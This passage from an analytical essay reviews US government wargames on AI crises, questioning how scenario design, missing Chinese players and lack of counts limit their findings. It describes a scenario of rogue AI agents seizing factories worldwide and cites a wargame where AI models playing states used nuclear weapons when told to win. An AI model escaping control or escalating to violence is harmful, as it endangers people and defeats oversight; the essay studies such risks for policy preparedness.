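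The Robot Insurgency players wanted cooperation to stop the rogue agents, not mutual restraint. Rogue agents that seize factories everywhere threaten both countries, so a government with any of the four orderings would want this help. Players also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. Some players in every group wanted plans to keep AI research going during the attack, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five plans that players thought the government should develop, and slowing AI development is not among them.

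Players were unsure how to contain the agents and considered options from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They doubted that the government could shut down only the vulnerable machines, because it did not know which ones were at risk and would depend on the companies that made them. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they rated government powers for AI crises.

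Players in all four groups wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI, set up before any crisis. After the attack on Hugging Face, the United States and China behaved much like the players, agreeing on an incident channel but not on slower development. But the real attack was much milder than the simulated crises, and both governments had trade reasons to show progress.

### Who sets the payoffs

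The players' choices depend heavily on the story the organisers write. Smith and colleagues say they deliberately emphasised the risk of loss of control because its potential size is often described as very large. They had the agents spread worldwide and intelligence agencies identify them within a week. The game might have ended very differently if the agents had damaged only China or the evidence had stayed ambiguous.

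Two Moonshots similarly begins with China already committed to a race. Beijing does not offer a verified limit in either turn, so players who wanted an entente had to propose it themselves. This makes their preference for restraint somewhat more impressive, but it also means the exercise did not test how the other players would have responded to a workable offer.

Players' choices in a wargame depend on their instructions as well as on events. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a wargame in which AI models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The models avoided war when they set their own goals, even after the organisers gave one side extra weapons. When the organisers told that side to settle the dispute on its terms, the models used nuclear weapons. The organisers ran each version only a few times, and AI models are poor stand-ins for officials,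 but instructions could influence people too. RAND asks its players what a crisis means for US national security, which may lead them to think about China's advantage before humanity's safety.

Rich Girven, a RAND researcher, describes the purpose of the Day After exercises as preparedness, which he calls a discipline to practise in advance. RAND did not design them to discover what officials want. Its analysts look for questions that players could not answer, capabilities they lacked and plans they wished they had. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, a synthesis of 26 games, follows the same approach. A list of missing capabilities can be very useful to a government, but it may not show officials' preferences, because people who would race to develop AI and people who would stop might well draw up the same list.

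### Impressions instead of counts

The published accounts describe what "participants" or "many participants" thought, but seldom give numbers. Even the most consistent result, the call for cooperation with China in all four Robot Insurgency groups, is tentative. If only half of all such groups would make that call, all four would still make it one time in 16. Smith and colleagues also changed the scenario slightly between runs, and a few outspoken players may have persuaded each group. The result is more credible because it appeared both in the group made up entirely of officials and in the group with only one official.

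Data from more simulations is becoming available. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of simulations, while the Day After reports described here cover at most 95 games, fewer if some games appear in more than one report. With hundreds of runs, RAND could publish tallies, such as how many players in each group recommended sabotage before and after learning who was responsible.

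Players don't face the consequences of their choices, and running more games would not change that. In Cyber Surprise, they could recommend sabotaging a Chinese system without facing the response. In 2025 China answered American tariffs by limiting exports of rare-earth minerals, and within months the US administration had agreed to let sales of Nvidia's H20 chip resume. An official who had lived through that might be more careful than a player. The lack of consequences could also make cooperation look easier, because a player who recommends an entente doesn't have to defend it to Congress.

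### Nobody playing Beijing

Nobody played the Chinese government in Robot Insurgency, so when the players decided to seek its help, no one could refuse, ask for chips in return or suspect that the story about rogue agents was a cover for an American attack. The exercise is therefore evidence of what Americans might want from Beijing, but not of whether Beijing would agree.

No exercise on advanced AI with Chinese officials as players seems to have published results. Their absence matters because the two sides can misread each other, as they did in a more general crisis simulation with American and Chinese teams. Swaine (2026), who helped to organise that closed-door exercise, reports in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* that the Chinese saw preparations for combat where the Americans thought they were signalling restraint. Plous described a similar misperception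 between the superpowers in the nuclear arms race.

Europeans have taken part in more AI exercises. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* draws on 17 games, held in Europe or with European scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026. It identifies what Europe would need to cope with harmful effects of AI, an aim that suits governments that expect others to build the leading systems. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day session in spring 2025 with CIGI, a think tank on international governance. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary and recommends that governments immediately assess the most challenging scenarios. Similar sessions in Washington, Beijing or Brussels would probably be classified, so outsiders may never see the exercises that reveal most about how a government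 ranks AI outcomes.
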